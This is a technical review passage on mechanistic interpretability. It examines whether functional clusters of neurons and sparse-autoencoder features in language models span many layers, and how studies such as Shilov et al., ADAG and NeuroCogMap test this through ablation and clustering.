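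All three tests replace activations with zero, which can give misleading results. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, selected 12 neurons in Qwen3-0.6B that seemed important for questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer over the wrong one by 27 percent, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the selected neurons' activations with their values from other capital questions also had almost no effect. These neurons had nearly the same activation on every question, typically about 2.5 with a variation of about 0.1. The model relied on this constant signal, and there was no sign that it carried information about a particular capital.

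Excluding the always-on neurons removes the most obvious cases of this kind. It wouldn't remove a neuron that is constant across questions about capitals, because those questions make up far less than 20 percent of all prompts. This matters more for a community that supposedly retrieves a fact than for one that makes the next word start with a vowel, because only the latter should behave similarly every time.

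### Six neurons after "an"

The clearest example in the study is the community that promotes words starting with a vowel after "an". Its six neurons are in layers 2, 5, 8, 12, 13 and 14. The full community passed the three tests on 20,339 prompts, and 99.7 percent of these ended in the article "an".

This shows that the community is specific to "an", but not that the model generally uses it after "an". To check whether it does, Shilov and colleagues sampled 8,000 prompts ending in "an", regardless of whether the community had passed on them.

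| Intervention in the six layers | Median KL divergence | Average change in probability of the top token |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the six neurons | 4.99 | 0.42 |
| Remove all neurons except four always-on ones | 3.15 | 0.38 |
| Keep only the six and the four always-on neurons | 0.053 | 0.08 |

The top token's average probability in the intact model was 0.57, so a change of 0.42 is very large. Keeping only six of the 86,016 neurons in these layers, plus the four always-on neurons, almost preserves the prediction. Removing the six neurons hardly changes the prediction for some prompts, including stock phrases such as "to give you an example", where the model apparently has other ways to predict the next word.

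Removing the six neurons harms the prediction more than removing nearly all the neurons in their layers, so the other neurons must make the prediction worse once the six are gone, perhaps by promoting words that would fit after a different article.

As a control, the researchers removed six random neurons, which left most predictions almost unchanged. This is a weak control because most neurons have little influence on any one prediction. A stronger one would be to remove six other neurons that score highly on the same prompts.

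### Redundant voting

Each of the six neurons is in a different layer, so removing one removes the community's entire contribution from that layer. Shilov and colleagues used this to test whether the community needs all its layers. They took 100 prompts on which the community had passed, removed everything from the six layers except the community and the always-on neurons, and tried all 64 combinations of keeping or removing the six neurons.

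| Community neurons kept | Average KL divergence |
|---|---|
| All six | 0.06 |
| Any five | 0.06 to 0.07 |
| Layers 5 and 14 | 0.07 |
| Layers 5 and 12 | About 0.2 |
| Layers 2, 8, 12 and 13 | 0.65 |
| Layer 14 | 0.68 |
| Layers 2, 8 and 13 | 2.20 |
| None | 4.56 |

The neuron in layer 14 has the strongest effect on its own, and adding the one in layer 5 almost fully restores the prediction. But the community also works without the layer-14 neuron, as long as enough of the others remain. Shilov and colleagues call this redundant voting. The neurons make separate contributions of different sizes, and one can partly substitute for another.

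Although the community spans six layers, the model seems to be doing much the same thing several times at different depths, rather than carrying out a six-step computation. A six-step computation would fail if any step were removed, but on these prompts two layers are enough and no single layer is necessary. The six neurons jointly cause the behavior in the sense that removing all of them destroys it.

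Other communities are less redundant. One community of seven neurons, spread over four layers between layers 23 and 27, copies names from earlier in the text. In one example, the prompt mentions a file called Delta.exe, and the model can no longer retrieve the name when the community is removed. Removing a single neuron in layer 23 raises the average divergence from 0.05 to 7.37, so the behavior depends critically on one neuron even though the community spans several layers.

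Yavuz found redundancy in groups chosen differently. The experiment used questions with an intermediate step, such as one that leads from *The Lion King* to its hero, Simba, and then to the villain, Scar. For each question, Yavuz picked 12 neurons and overwrote their activations with those from a simpler question whose answer was the intermediate step. In 28 of 32 cases, across three models with one to two billion parameters, the model then ranked the intermediate answer (Simba) above the final one. Overwriting 12 random neurons never had this effect.

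Yavuz tested all 4,096 possible subsets of twelve neurons. The smallest subset that changed the answer had between one and eight neurons, depending on the case. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neuron in common each changed the answer alone. This was more frequent when the model initially had only a slight preference for the right answer (13 of 15 cases) than when the preference was stronger (4 of 13), although Yavuz chose the dividing line after seeing some of the results. Part of the effect was simply disruption, since activations from an unrelated two-step question also weakened the right answer considerably.

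Ablating a whole group therefore can't establish that every member matters, or that no other group could perform the same function. It also can't establish that the function needs every layer the group spans.

### How many predictions the communities explain

Shilov and colleagues call a prompt "explained" if at least one community passes all three tests on it. The explanation covers only the layers in which the community passed.

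| Layers in which one community must pass | Maximum community size | Share of held-out prompts |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 128 neurons | 10.3% |
| At least 4 | 128 neurons | 8.7% |
| At least 12 | 128 neurons | 3.3% |
| At least 1 | 16 neurons | 6.7% |
| At least 8 | 16 neurons | 2.5% |

Most of the explained prompts meet the four-layer requirement. On one prompt in forty, at most 16 neurons, together with the always-on neurons, can replace the MLP neurons of eight or more layers. This is some of the strongest evidence that small groups of neurons spread over many layers can account for a prediction.

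However, the numbers don't show that every counted layer matters. Suppose a community has one neuron in layer 10 that determines the prediction and another in layer 15 that does nothing, and layer 15 as a whole is unimportant for this prompt. Removing both neurons, or both layers, changes the prediction because of layer 10, and keeping only the two neurons preserves it. The community therefore passes as spanning two layers, even though only its layer 10 neuron affects the prediction. Testing layer necessity for each layer separately would rule this out, but the researchers test the layers as a set.

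Removing one layer at a time would not fully solve the problem either, because all six layers of the "an" community would appear unnecessary. A better measure would average the effect of adding a layer's neurons over many combinations of the other layers, which the 64 combinations for "an" would allow.

As a baseline, Shilov and colleagues took the communities that explained at least one prompt and randomly swapped neurons between them within each layer, so every community kept its size and its layers. In an experiment with one million discovery prompts, the real communities explained 9.94 percent of test prompts and the shuffled ones explained 2.91 percent. The real communities contain better combinations of neurons, but nearly 3 percent is a lot for shuffled communities, possibly because the shuffle reuses influential neurons and a single one may be enough for a community to pass in one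 layer.

The shuffled communities have the same layers as the real ones, so this baseline can't show whether the real communities span more layers than expected. The researchers also report the baseline only for prompts explained in at least one layer, so we don't know how many prompts shuffled communities would explain in four or twelve layers. Those figures would be the most useful for claims about span.

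The same experiment bears on clusters built from activations. When Shilov and colleagues selected the five neurons per layer by the size of their activation alone, the resulting communities explained only 2.72 percent of prompts, slightly fewer than the shuffled communities. Selecting by gradient alone gave 6.31 percent. At least for this kind of search, strong activity is a poor guide to which neurons jointly determine a prediction. (It doesn't follow that the Qwen modules would fail such a test, since Yu and colleagues grouped neurons by how their activity varies across prompts.)

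The explained prompts mostly involve simple behaviors. Shilov and colleagues had a language model classify 5,281 communities, each of which explained at least ten prompts:

| Behavior | Share of communities | Share of explained prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Common phrases | 42.3% | 31.3% |
| Suppressing particular tokens | 19.5% | 19.6% |
| Formatting | 9.3% | 19.4% |
| Topic | 9.0% | 3.0% |
| Completing parts of words | 8.0% | 6.0% |
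| Retrieval and computation | 3.7% | 2.9% |
| Grammar | 2.9% | 15.3% |
| Other | 5.3% | 2.5% |

The researchers warn that some of these labels may be inaccurate or too broad. If the labels are right, a few grammar communities contribute a great deal to the model's output, while only a small part of the collection handles retrieval and reasoning, which people usually mean when they talk about locating a skill.

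### What the design fixes

The search starts with five neurons from every layer, so about 97 percent of the possible links cross layers, almost the same share as for random pairs. A cross-layer link alone is therefore not evidence that a functional cluster spans layers.

The quota has a more important effect on wide groups within a layer. The multiplication community has 42 neurons in four layers, but no prompt can list more than 20 of them, so the search has to combine prompts that bring out different members. A group of 42 neurons spread evenly over 30 layers would not reach this limit. Because the design makes what Helm-Burger called horizontal groups harder to find, the concentration of the arithmetic communities is more convincing.

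The quota also requires every layer to contribute five neurons to every list, even if the layer hardly matters for that prompt. A neuron that reliably ranks fifth in such a layer can get links as strong as those of a neuron that determines the answer. This could add extra layers to a community, and the three tests might not detect them, as the example with layers 10 and 15 shows.

### Spans compared with chance

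An earlier table compared six of the communities with random sets of the same size. Shilov and colleagues give counts for seven more. The chance column again shows the values expected if neurons were drawn evenly from 30 layers.

| What the community does | Neurons | Layers | Layers expected by chance | First and last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completes LaTeX commands | 11 | 10 | 9.3 | 0 and 25 |
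| Promotes "each" in "each other" | 6 | 5 | 5.5 | 12 and 29 |
| Detects the plural -s | 9 | 7 | 7.9 | 0 and 6 |
| Copies a name from the text | 7 | 4 | 6.3 | 23 and 27 |
| Chooses "st", "nd" or "rd" after a number | 21 | 9 | 15.3 | 1 and 27 |
| Detects the adverb ending -ly | 8 | 2 | 7.1 | 0 and 1 |
| Suppresses "fraction" | 2 | 1 | 2.0 | 29 and 29 |

Three of the 13 communities, those for "an", "there is/are" and LaTeX, span slightly more layers than chance predicts. Those for HTML tags, "each other" and the plural span about as many as chance predicts, and the other seven span fewer, some far fewer. The researchers picked these examples to illustrate different behaviors, so the proportions may not hold for the full collection.

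The number of layers a community occupies isn't enough to show how localized it is in depth. The plural community's nine neurons occupy seven layers, which is close to the number expected by chance, but these are the first seven layers of the model. Only about four in 100,000 random sets of nine neurons would fit within seven consecutive layers anywhere in the model, so the community is strongly localized in depth, though not in a single layer. Even the "an" community is somewhat compact. Its six neurons lie within 13 consecutive layers, as would about 5 percent of random sets of six.

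Shilov and colleagues sampled 1,000 communities from the wider collection, favoring those that explain many prompts, and plotted each one's size and number of layers. The most common communities are small, span two or three layers, and often handle single tokens or common phrases. Others span roughly 15 layers. A random set needs only about 20 neurons to span 15 layers, so whether the widest communities are unusual depends on how many neurons they contain.

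Depth also varies with the type of behavior. Communities that suppress or promote particular tokens are concentrated in the last layers, and grammar communities appear mostly from layer 18 onward. Retrieval and computation communities peak around layers 17 to 22. Communities that complete parts of words peak at layer 0 and again around layers 15 to 17. Most behaviors are thus concentrated in a particular region of the network. A random choice of layers would not produce such regions, although the choice of five neurons per layer might blur them.

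### What the search leaves out

About nine in ten held-out prompts remain unexplained. Some predictions may depend on too many neurons for any small group to pass the tests. In other cases, the discovery prompts may have included too few examples, or the algorithm may have split up a real group. Searching at several levels of detail helps. The six values of γ together explain 10.3 percent of prompts, compared with 5.7 percent for the best single value. Going from six values to 14 adds less than a tenth of a percentage point, so more levels are unlikely to help much.

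At each value of γ, a neuron can belong to at most one community. Pooling the six results lets it appear in several, but with superposition, this limit within each result is still likely to break up some groups that share neurons.

The search leaves out attention heads. The copying community may well work alongside induction heads, but the researchers did not test this. The search also leaves out layers 30 and 31, where influence was spread over more neurons even on individual prompts. Communities that suppress tokens are concentrated late in the network, so some probably continue into those layers.

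Both the scores and the interventions apply only to the last token, which is the most serious restriction for questions about span. If the prompt is "2+5=", some neurons may process the 2 and the 5 at their own positions, and attention then carries the results to the equals sign. The search can find only the neurons that act at the equals sign. In *ADAG*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured how often neurons contribute from earlier tokens in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. More than half the time, the layer-0 neuron that contributed most to a prediction was at an earlier token. Contributions from later layers came from earlier tokens less often. Shilov and colleagues' search therefore probably misses more in the early layers than in the late ones, and some of their communities may be the final part of a group that starts earlier in both the text and the network.

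### Groups of neurons with the same role

ADAG follows neurons at all token positions, but on a narrow set of prompts. It builds on *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which traced how Llama 3.1 8B Instruct answers questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" An attribution method identified 257 influential neurons for this question. The researchers picked 23 with informative descriptions and sorted them by hand into six groups.

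| Group | Neurons | Layers | Layers expected by chance | First and last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dallas | 2 | 2 | 2.0 | 0 and 5 |
| State | 6 | 5 | 5.6 | 0 and 21 |
| Capital | 6 | 6 | 5.6 | 3 and 20 |
| Texas | 2 | 2 | 2.0 | 6 and 21 |
| Say a capital | 4 | 3 | 3.8 | 17 and 23 |
| Say Austin | 3 | 2 | 2.9 | 30 and 31 |

The "State" and "Capital" groups are spread across layers about as widely as random sets. The groups that prepare the answer are in later layers, as expected. The procedure did not require a group to cross layers. However, people chose the members by their descriptions, and a different selection from the 257 neurons could have given different spans.

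The researchers multiplied the activations of each group by a fixed factor. For every group except "State", this changed the model's top answer in a way that fit the group. When they suppressed the "Texas" group, for instance, the model named the capital of a different state. As in the copying community, one neuron can account for much of a group's effect. Changing the activation of a single layer-23 neuron from the "Say a capital" group switched the top answer from the capital to the state in most of 50 such questions.

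ADAG automates the grouping. It gives each neuron two profiles on every prompt. The input profile shows how much each token of the prompt contributed to the neuron's activation, and the output profile shows how much the neuron contributed to the scores of the model's top five answers. To compare two neurons, ADAG computes the cosine similarity of their input profiles and of their output profiles, sets negative values to zero, and takes the harmonic mean of the two, so neurons count as similar only if both profiles match. It averages the result over the prompts on which both neurons are influential, then applies spectral clustering.

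The harmonic mean is low when either similarity is low. If the input profiles have a similarity of 0.8 and the output profiles 0.2, the harmonic mean is 0.32, while the ordinary mean would be 0.5. Two neurons that respond to the same word but push the answer in opposite directions have a similarity of zero, so ADAG separates neurons that Shilov and colleagues' scores could group together.

The method has no layer term and no quota for each layer, and two neurons in the same layer can be just as similar as two in different layers. This makes it a fairer way to study whether clusters span layers than clustering by connection weights or by the top five neurons in each layer. Depth still has some influence because the neurons' input profiles change with it. In the first three layers, a neuron's activation depends mostly on the preceding eight tokens, while neurons in later layers depend increasingly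 on more distant text.

Arora and colleagues don't report how many layers their automatic clusters span, but they do report silhouette scores. For the questions about capitals, the score was 0.07 with 16 clusters and 0.19 with 64, both below the usual threshold for even weak clusters. Another variant reached 0.27 with 64 clusters, but its clusters varied widely in size, and 5.2 percent of the pairs within clusters had opposite effects on all the answers. The method they chose had almost no such pairs. Without a shuffled baseline, it is hard to judge how much structure a score of 0.19 represents.

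The effects of switching clusters off are easier to interpret. The intact model answers the Dallas question with "Austin" at 96.5 percent probability. For 22 of the 25 clusters tested on this question, switching the cluster off left that probability above 94 percent. But without a cluster labeled "capital city first token", the model answered "Texas" with 93.4 percent probability. Switching off the same cluster for a question about a city in California changed the top answer from "Sacramento" to "California". Without a cluster labeled "Dallas Texas", the probability of "Austin" fell to 52.7 percent, while the probabilities of "Oklahoma" and "Atlanta" rose to 22.1 and 11.8 percent.

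In a second experiment, Arora and colleagues studied a prompt that sometimes gets the model to give dangerous advice about medication. They sorted the influential neurons into 20 clusters and sampled 50 responses for each intervention. The unaltered model gave harmful advice 28 percent of the time. Switching off a cluster of 13 neurons that responds to the word "pills" raised this to 88 percent, while doubling the activations of a cluster of 23 neurons that responds to "ridiculous" raised it to 90 percent. The experiment did not test random sets of neurons, but the other clusters provide a rough comparison. Switching off any of them gave rates between 0 and 56 percent, and doubling any of them gave rates between 22 and 66 percent. The "pills" and "ridiculous" interventions therefore raised the rate more than the others did, although almost any intervention can shift it considerably. Switching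 off the "pills" cluster also made 21 percent of responses incoherent, up from 5 percent.

ADAG had less success with addition. Arora and colleagues traced all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100 and divided the neurons into 256 clusters. Many of these had recognizable roles, such as responding to even sums or to sums near 42. But for 18 + 24, neither switching off nor doubling any single cluster changed the model's top answer. The most effective intervention reduced the probability of "42" to about 70 percent. Shilov and colleagues, by contrast, found an addition community of eight neurons in layers 18 and 19 that passed their tests on a range of sums. The two experiments use different versions of the model and different interventions, so the results don't necessarily conflict. If several clusters can each support the right answer, as the neurons in the "an" community can, changing it would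 require switching off several together, and Arora and colleagues tested the clusters only one at a time.

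## Neurons selected by task and where they sit in depth

Researchers can start from a task, such as adding two numbers, and look for the neurons that matter most for it. Those neurons form a group. If the researchers select from the whole model, with no quota for each layer, the group can be in one layer or spread across many. This lets them check whether functional groups span layers without relying on a clustering algorithm.

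### Selecting neurons by how active they are

Pochinkov, Jones and Rahman (2024), in *Modularity in Transformers*, compared the average activity of each neuron in Mistral 7B on specialized text, such as medical papers or computer code, with its average activity on general text. They ranked the neurons by the ratio of the two averages and pruned the most specialized ones until the model's accuracy on the specialized text had fallen by 20 percent. On average, this required pruning 3.4 percent of the neurons.

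As one would hope, pruning the neurons selected for PubMed Central, a collection of medical papers, reduced the model's score on a professional medicine test to 65 percent of its original value, but its score on professional law only to 98 percent. Unexpectedly, pruning the neurons selected for philosophy papers cut accuracy on European Parliament proceedings to 44 percent of its original value, while pruning the neurons selected for the proceedings themselves cut it only to 78 percent.

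Pochinkov and colleagues then checked whether the selected neurons fell into the single-layer clusters that MoEfication produces. They took an equal proportion of neurons from every layer, so the comparison shows how well the two groupings agree at each depth, but not where the specialized neurons are concentrated. Their measure is 0.5 if the selected neurons are spread evenly over a layer's 128 clusters and 1 if they are all in one cluster. A random selection would score about 0.64, because there are fewer than four selected neurons per cluster on average and chance makes the spread uneven. Agreement was higher than in an untrained copy of the model, and higher in early and late layers than in the middle.

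When the researchers selected neurons the same way in the untrained copy, the pattern of which kinds of text shared neurons resembled the trained model's. They take this as a sign that training refines structure that already exists. A simpler explanation is that similar texts produce similar activations in almost any network, including a random one. Either way, finding that related tasks share neurons doesn't by itself show that the model has learned to group them.

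AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *The LLM Language Network*, borrowed a method that neuroscientists use to find the language areas of the brain. They gave models 240 sentences and 240 strings of made-up words, and selected the 1 percent of units whose activations differed most between the two. Setting these units to zero in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct reduced its average score on three language benchmarks from 77.1 to 55.9, while zeroing random units reduced it only to 76.1. All ten models they tested showed a similar contrast.

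The method worked less well for reasoning. The researchers looked for units for demanding thought by comparing hard and easy arithmetic, and for units for social reasoning by comparing stories about people with false beliefs and stories about outdated photographs or maps. They found evidence of specialized units in only three of ten models for arithmetic and four of ten for social reasoning. In Qwen2.5-3B, for example, zeroing the arithmetic units reduced accuracy on a math benchmark from 48.8 to 39.8 percent, but zeroing random units reduced it to 39.4 percent.

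In *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025) repeated the reasoning experiments on larger models and more benchmarks, but zeroing the selected units did no more damage overall than zeroing random ones. On the math benchmark, zeroing the least active units did significantly more damage than zeroing the most active ones. Zeroing the units selected for arithmetic also hurt social reasoning more than zeroing the units selected for social reasoning.

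Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, question the language result too. The problem, as in Liu and colleagues' masking experiment, is that the method is likely to select the few units with unusually large values, up to 20 times those of others in the same layer. The random sets would rarely contain such units.

These units are also a poor guide to layer span. They are entries of the residual stream, recorded after each block, rather than MLP neurons. The stream carries every entry forward, so an entry that reacts strongly to sentences after layer 10 will often do so after layer 11 as well, and the same entry can be selected many times, once for each layer. AlKhamissi and colleagues also found that the social-reasoning units were spread over more layers than the others, and suggest that this may be because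 they had only ten stories of each kind. If so, the wide span comes from noise, because poor selection makes any group look more like a random sample of the network, which would span many layers.

### Minimal pairs and attribution patching

In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) selected MLP neurons by their estimated influence instead of their activity. They used 46 tasks in four domains that depend on different networks in the human brain: language (8 tasks), formal reasoning such as arithmetic, logic and code (20), physical reasoning (9) and social reasoning (9). They studied six models from the Mistral, Qwen, OLMo and Llama families, with 24 to 123 billion parameters and 40 to 88 layers.

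Each task consists of minimal pairs, or pairs of prompts that differ in one relevant detail and have different answers. For example, "The keys on the table" should be followed by "are", and "The key on the table" by "is". In a pair from the social domain, Ali has either won or lost a competition, and the answer is how Ali feels. The researchers kept only pairs on which the model got both answers right.

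They then scored every neuron with attribution patching:

score = (activation on the original prompt − activation on the alternative prompt) × gradient

The gradient here measures how the model's preference for the right answer over the alternative changes with the neuron's activation. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 3 after "keys" and 1 after "key", and the gradient is 0.2. Its score is (3 − 1) × 0.2 = 0.4, an estimate of how much the preference for "are" would fall if the neuron's activation were 1 instead of 3. A neuron whose activation differs between the prompts but has no effect on the verb has a gradient of zero, so it scores zero. A neuron with the same activation on both prompts also scores zero, so the method excludes constant signals, such as those Yavuz found for questions about capitals.

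Han and colleagues added up each neuron's scores over all the pairs in a task and kept the top 0.1 percent, which is between 1,311 and 2,523 neurons depending on the model. They pooled neurons from all layers, with no quota per layer. They kept only neurons with positive scores, so no group can include a neuron that works against the right answer.

### Shared neurons within and across domains

The researchers measured the overlap between two tasks by dividing the number of neurons in both groups by the number in at least one. The overlap averaged 12.9 percent for tasks in the same domain and 3.0 percent for tasks in different domains. With 2,000 neurons per task, two tasks share about 460 neurons within a domain and about 120 across domains. Both numbers are far higher than the roughly two neurons that random groups would share.

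They next clustered the tasks into four groups by their overlaps and compared these clusters with the four domains using the adjusted Rand index. The index is based on pairs of tasks, and 290 of the 1,035 possible pairs share a domain. It equals (B − E)/(M − E), where B is the number of pairs that share both a cluster and a domain, E is the value of B expected by chance, and M is the average of the number of pairs that share a cluster and the number that share a domain.

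For example, suppose a clustering matches the domains except that it puts three formal tasks with the social ones. The clustering then puts 266 pairs together, and B is 239. E is 290 × 266/1,035 = 74.5 and M is 278, so the index is 164.5/203.5 = 0.81. With four misplaced tasks it would be 0.75. Han and colleagues' clustering scored 0.78, so it recovered the domains with only a few errors. These are clusters of tasks, however, so a good score doesn't mean the neurons themselves form four clusters.

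To test the neurons' effects, the researchers took the top neurons for one task and replaced their activations while the model worked on another task. The new values came from the alternative version of the second task's prompt. They did this for all 2,070 ordered pairs of tasks. Accuracy fell by 25.9 percentage points on average when the two tasks were in the same domain, and by 2.5 points when they were not. (Averaging the figures reported for each model gives 23.5 and 2.7.)

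| Domain | Overlap within domain | Overlap with other domains | Accuracy drop, same domain | Accuracy drop, other domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal reasoning | 14.2% | 3.1% | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Language | 9.9% | 1.0% | 20.4 | 0.5 |
| Physical reasoning | 12.7% | 4.7% | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 8.6% | 3.0% | 7.9 | 2.0 |

The difference in accuracy drops is not statistically significant for social reasoning. For the other domains the evidence is strong, and neurons from other domains are a better control than random neurons because they are also influential. But the size of the drops depends on the type of intervention. Values from the alternative prompt push the model toward a particular wrong answer. Using average activations instead in Qwen2.5-32B reduced the drop within formal reasoning from 32.9 points to 8.0, and within physical reasoning from 14.9 to 1.8. The drops across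 domains were even smaller.

The separation also depends on how many neurons count as important:

| Neurons selected per task | Overlap within domains | Overlap across domains | Ratio | Overlap of random groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 12.8% | 2.4% | 5.4 | 0.03% |
| 0.1% | 12.9% | 3.0% | 4.3 | 0.05% |
| 1% | 9.8% | 4.7% | 2.1 | 0.5% |
| 5% | 14.1% | 10.2% | 1.4 | 2.6% |

The most influential neurons are fairly specific to a domain, while the many neurons with smaller effects are much less so. This may help explain why Hanna and colleagues found weaker separation, since their circuits had to preserve at least 85 percent of a model's performance on a task, which requires more than its most influential parts. Across ten tasks in five models, two circuits for grammar or word knowledge had a median overlap of 15 percent, compared with 11 percent for one such circuit and a circuit for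 reasoning or factual recall. These figures count connections between attention heads and whole MLPs, not neurons, so they aren't directly comparable with the neuron results. The two kinds of task separated more clearly when Hanna and colleagues tested how well one task's circuit could perform another task.

*When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) used attribution to find neurons specific to Chinese or English in 17 models. Ablating the Chinese neurons hurt Chinese significantly more than English in every model, but the reverse effect from ablating the English neurons was not robust. Which language had identifiable neurons, and how cleanly they separated, depended on how the researchers defined importance.

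### Could the prompts explain the result?

Tasks in the same domain use similar words, and similar text can produce shared neurons without any learned specialization, as the untrained model in Pochinkov and colleagues' study shows. Han and colleagues addressed this in two ways.

They ran the same procedure on GPT-2 small, which can do the language tasks but not the reasoning ones. It got both prompts right for 77 percent of the language pairs but for only 3 to 9 percent of the pairs in the other domains, where random guessing would get 25 percent. It usually ranked the same answer higher for both prompts. Overlap within domains was 2.7 times the overlap across domains, compared with 3.5 to 5.9 times in the large models. Without the language tasks, the ratio fell to 1.6 and was only borderline significant. The pairs and the method alone therefore don't produce the full pattern. But attribution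 patching has little to measure when a model's output barely changes between the two prompts, so GPT-2 small is a weaker control than a model that responds to the difference without reasoning about it.

The researchers also clustered the tasks by the similarity of their prompts. The best of four similarity measures, based on sentence embeddings (vectors that represent a sentence's meaning), gave an adjusted Rand index of 0.39, half the value from clustering by shared neurons. Being in the same domain still predicted neuron overlap after they adjusted for prompt similarity, although the effect was much smaller when they adjusted using sentence embeddings than with the other three measures.

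Prompt similarity seems to explain part of the pattern, but not all of it. Tasks may also share neurons because they have similar answers. Most of the formal tasks, including several about code, have numbers as answers. Neurons that favor one number over another could be important for all of these tasks without doing any arithmetic. The similarity measures used only the prompts, so they can't rule this out.

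### Same layers, different neurons

Han and colleagues plotted the depth of the selected neurons, averaged over the six models. The neurons for all four domains are concentrated in the same middle-to-late layers, but within those layers the neurons mostly differ from domain to domain. Language is the only domain that also has many neurons in the early layers.

Grouping neurons by function therefore gives different results from grouping them by layer. We can infer little about which domain a neuron serves from its being in one of these middle-to-late layers, and the neurons for one domain are not confined to a layer of their own. The ablation results support this. The neurons for the three reasoning domains sit at roughly the same depths, so the different effects of ablating them can't come simply from one domain having neurons in more important layers.

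Consistent with this, every MLP in the model was part of every circuit Hanna and colleagues found, and the connections shared by all the circuits ran through the whole depth of the network. An analysis that treats each MLP as a single unit would show that all tasks use the same MLPs, but not whether they use different neurons within them.

The early language neurons are harder to interpret. Han and colleagues suggest that early layers parse the text and later layers reason about the result. However, like Shilov and colleagues, they scored neurons only at the last token, which could produce the same pattern. In some language tasks, the word that differs between the two prompts comes right before the answer, as in "Some customers know these" and "Some customers know this", so neurons in the first layer can respond to the difference. In most physical tasks, both prompts end in "Answer:" and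 differ earlier in the text, so the method misses any early neurons that process the difference where it occurs. Reasoning may therefore begin in earlier layers than the study indicates.

We also don't know how widely each group is spread across layers compared with chance. Han and colleagues report neither an effective number of layers nor a random baseline. Counting layers would be uninformative for groups this large. However, a concentration in middle-to-late layers implies that the groups are less evenly spread than random ones.

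The results also don't show that a domain's neurons act as a unit. "The language neurons" are eight groups, one for each task, and two tasks in the same domain typically share less than a quarter of their neurons. Attribution patching scores each neuron separately, so a group can contain neurons that have no effect on each other. They could each contribute separately to the same answer, much like the six neurons in Shilov and colleagues' "an" community. Like Liu and colleagues, the researchers intervened on each group's neurons in all their layers at once, so most of the drop in accuracy could come from a single layer.

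## Clusters of learned features and parameter components

Most of the clusters so far consist of neurons, which are hard to assign to a single cluster because of superposition. Some researchers therefore break the model down into learned units that each do fewer things, then cluster those. The units are directions in the model's activations, such as sparse autoencoder features, or pieces of its weight matrices. The choice matters when counting the layers a cluster spans, because a direction can be present at a layer that doesn't use it, whereas a piece of a weight matrix belongs to the layer that uses it.

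### NeuroCogMap's parcels

*NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models*, published in July 2026, groups sparse autoencoder features into "parcels", a term from neuroscience for functional regions of the cortex. The main map covers Gemma2-2B, which has 26 layers. A separate autoencoder for each layer turns the residual stream into 16,384 features, so there are about 426,000 in all. The researchers built the parcels in four steps:

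1. Run the model on questions and answers from many benchmarks, and average each feature's activation over each sentence of the answer.
2. Discard features that are active on fewer than 3 percent of sentences or that respond too broadly. Only 25,968 features remain, about 6 percent.
3. Compress the remaining activity profiles, keeping at least 80 percent of the variance.
4. Assign each feature to the parcel with the lowest cost, update the parcels, and repeat.

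The finished map has 270 parcels of 19 to 577 features, with a median of 82. Step 2 probably removes many of the most specific features, because a feature for one rare topic would seldom be active on as many as 3 percent of sentences.

To check that features were a better choice than neurons, the researchers had a language model read descriptions of the parcels and predict which would be most active on new examples. Its predictions were more accurate than those based on neurons, random clusters or keywords. In a separate map of Llama-3.1-8B, the correlation with actual activity was 0.27, compared with 0.17 for the best alternative. The descriptions therefore capture some, but far from all, of what makes a parcel active.

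### The layer penalty

The clustering isn't layer-blind. The cost of assigning a feature to a parcel is

1 − cosine similarity + 0.01 × average distance in layers,

where the similarity is between the feature's activity and the parcel's average, and the distance is between the feature and the parcel's current members. A feature in layer 5 thus pays 15 × 0.01 = 0.15 to join a parcel that sits wholly in layer 20. If its similarity to that parcel is 0.7, the total cost is 0.45. A parcel in layer 5 with a similarity of only 0.6 costs 0.4, so the feature joins the less similar parcel because it is closer.

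| Where the parcel's features are | Penalty for a feature in layer 5 | Similarity needed to match a layer-5 parcel with 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| All in layer 5 | 0 | 0.600 |
| Half in layer 5, half in layer 20 | 0.075 | 0.675 |
| Spread evenly over 26 layers | 0.087 | 0.687 |
| All in layer 20 | 0.150 | 0.750 |

The penalty also reinforces itself. Once most of a parcel's features come from a few layers, adding another feature from those layers incurs a smaller penalty than adding one from elsewhere. This bias is the opposite of the one in weight clustering, where a single-layer cluster always gets the worst possible score. A parcel that spanned many layers despite the penalty would therefore be more surprising than a weight cluster that spanned many layers.

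The researchers wanted parcels that were "layer-coherent but not layer-exclusive", and they describe the features in each parcel as distributed across layers. The tables of the 270 parcels give names, functions and sizes, but not layers. One diagram shows an example, a parcel for contradictions with features in layers 4 to 7, 11, 13 and 15. If that list is complete, the parcel occupies fewer layers than chance would predict. Even 19 features, the size of the smallest parcel, would fall in about 14 of the 26 layers if drawn evenly at random, and 82 features would fall in about 25. The penalty may explain some of this concentration.

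The penalty could also have split functions that cross layers. At least three parcels are named "Symbolic Math Reasoning", and two are named "Self-Help Guidance". These may be different functions with similar descriptions, or early and late parts of the same function. Comparing their layers would be an easy way to find out.

### How the researchers chose 270

They tried every multiple of ten from 10 to 300 as the number of clusters and scored the results partly with the gap statistic. This statistic uses the total spread within clusters, W, usually the sum of squared distances from each point to its cluster's center. Adding clusters lowers W even in data with no structure, so the gap statistic compares ln W for the real data with its average for random reference data.

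Suppose W is 400 for the real data and 600 for the reference data with 100 clusters. The gap is ln(600/400) = 0.41. With 200 clusters the values are 300 and 480, and the gap is 0.47. With 300 clusters they are 260 and 400, and the gap is 0.43. The real data are therefore most tightly clustered, relative to chance, at 200 clusters. Unlike the silhouette score, the gap statistic includes a chance baseline, but only for how compact the clusters are, not for how many layers they span.

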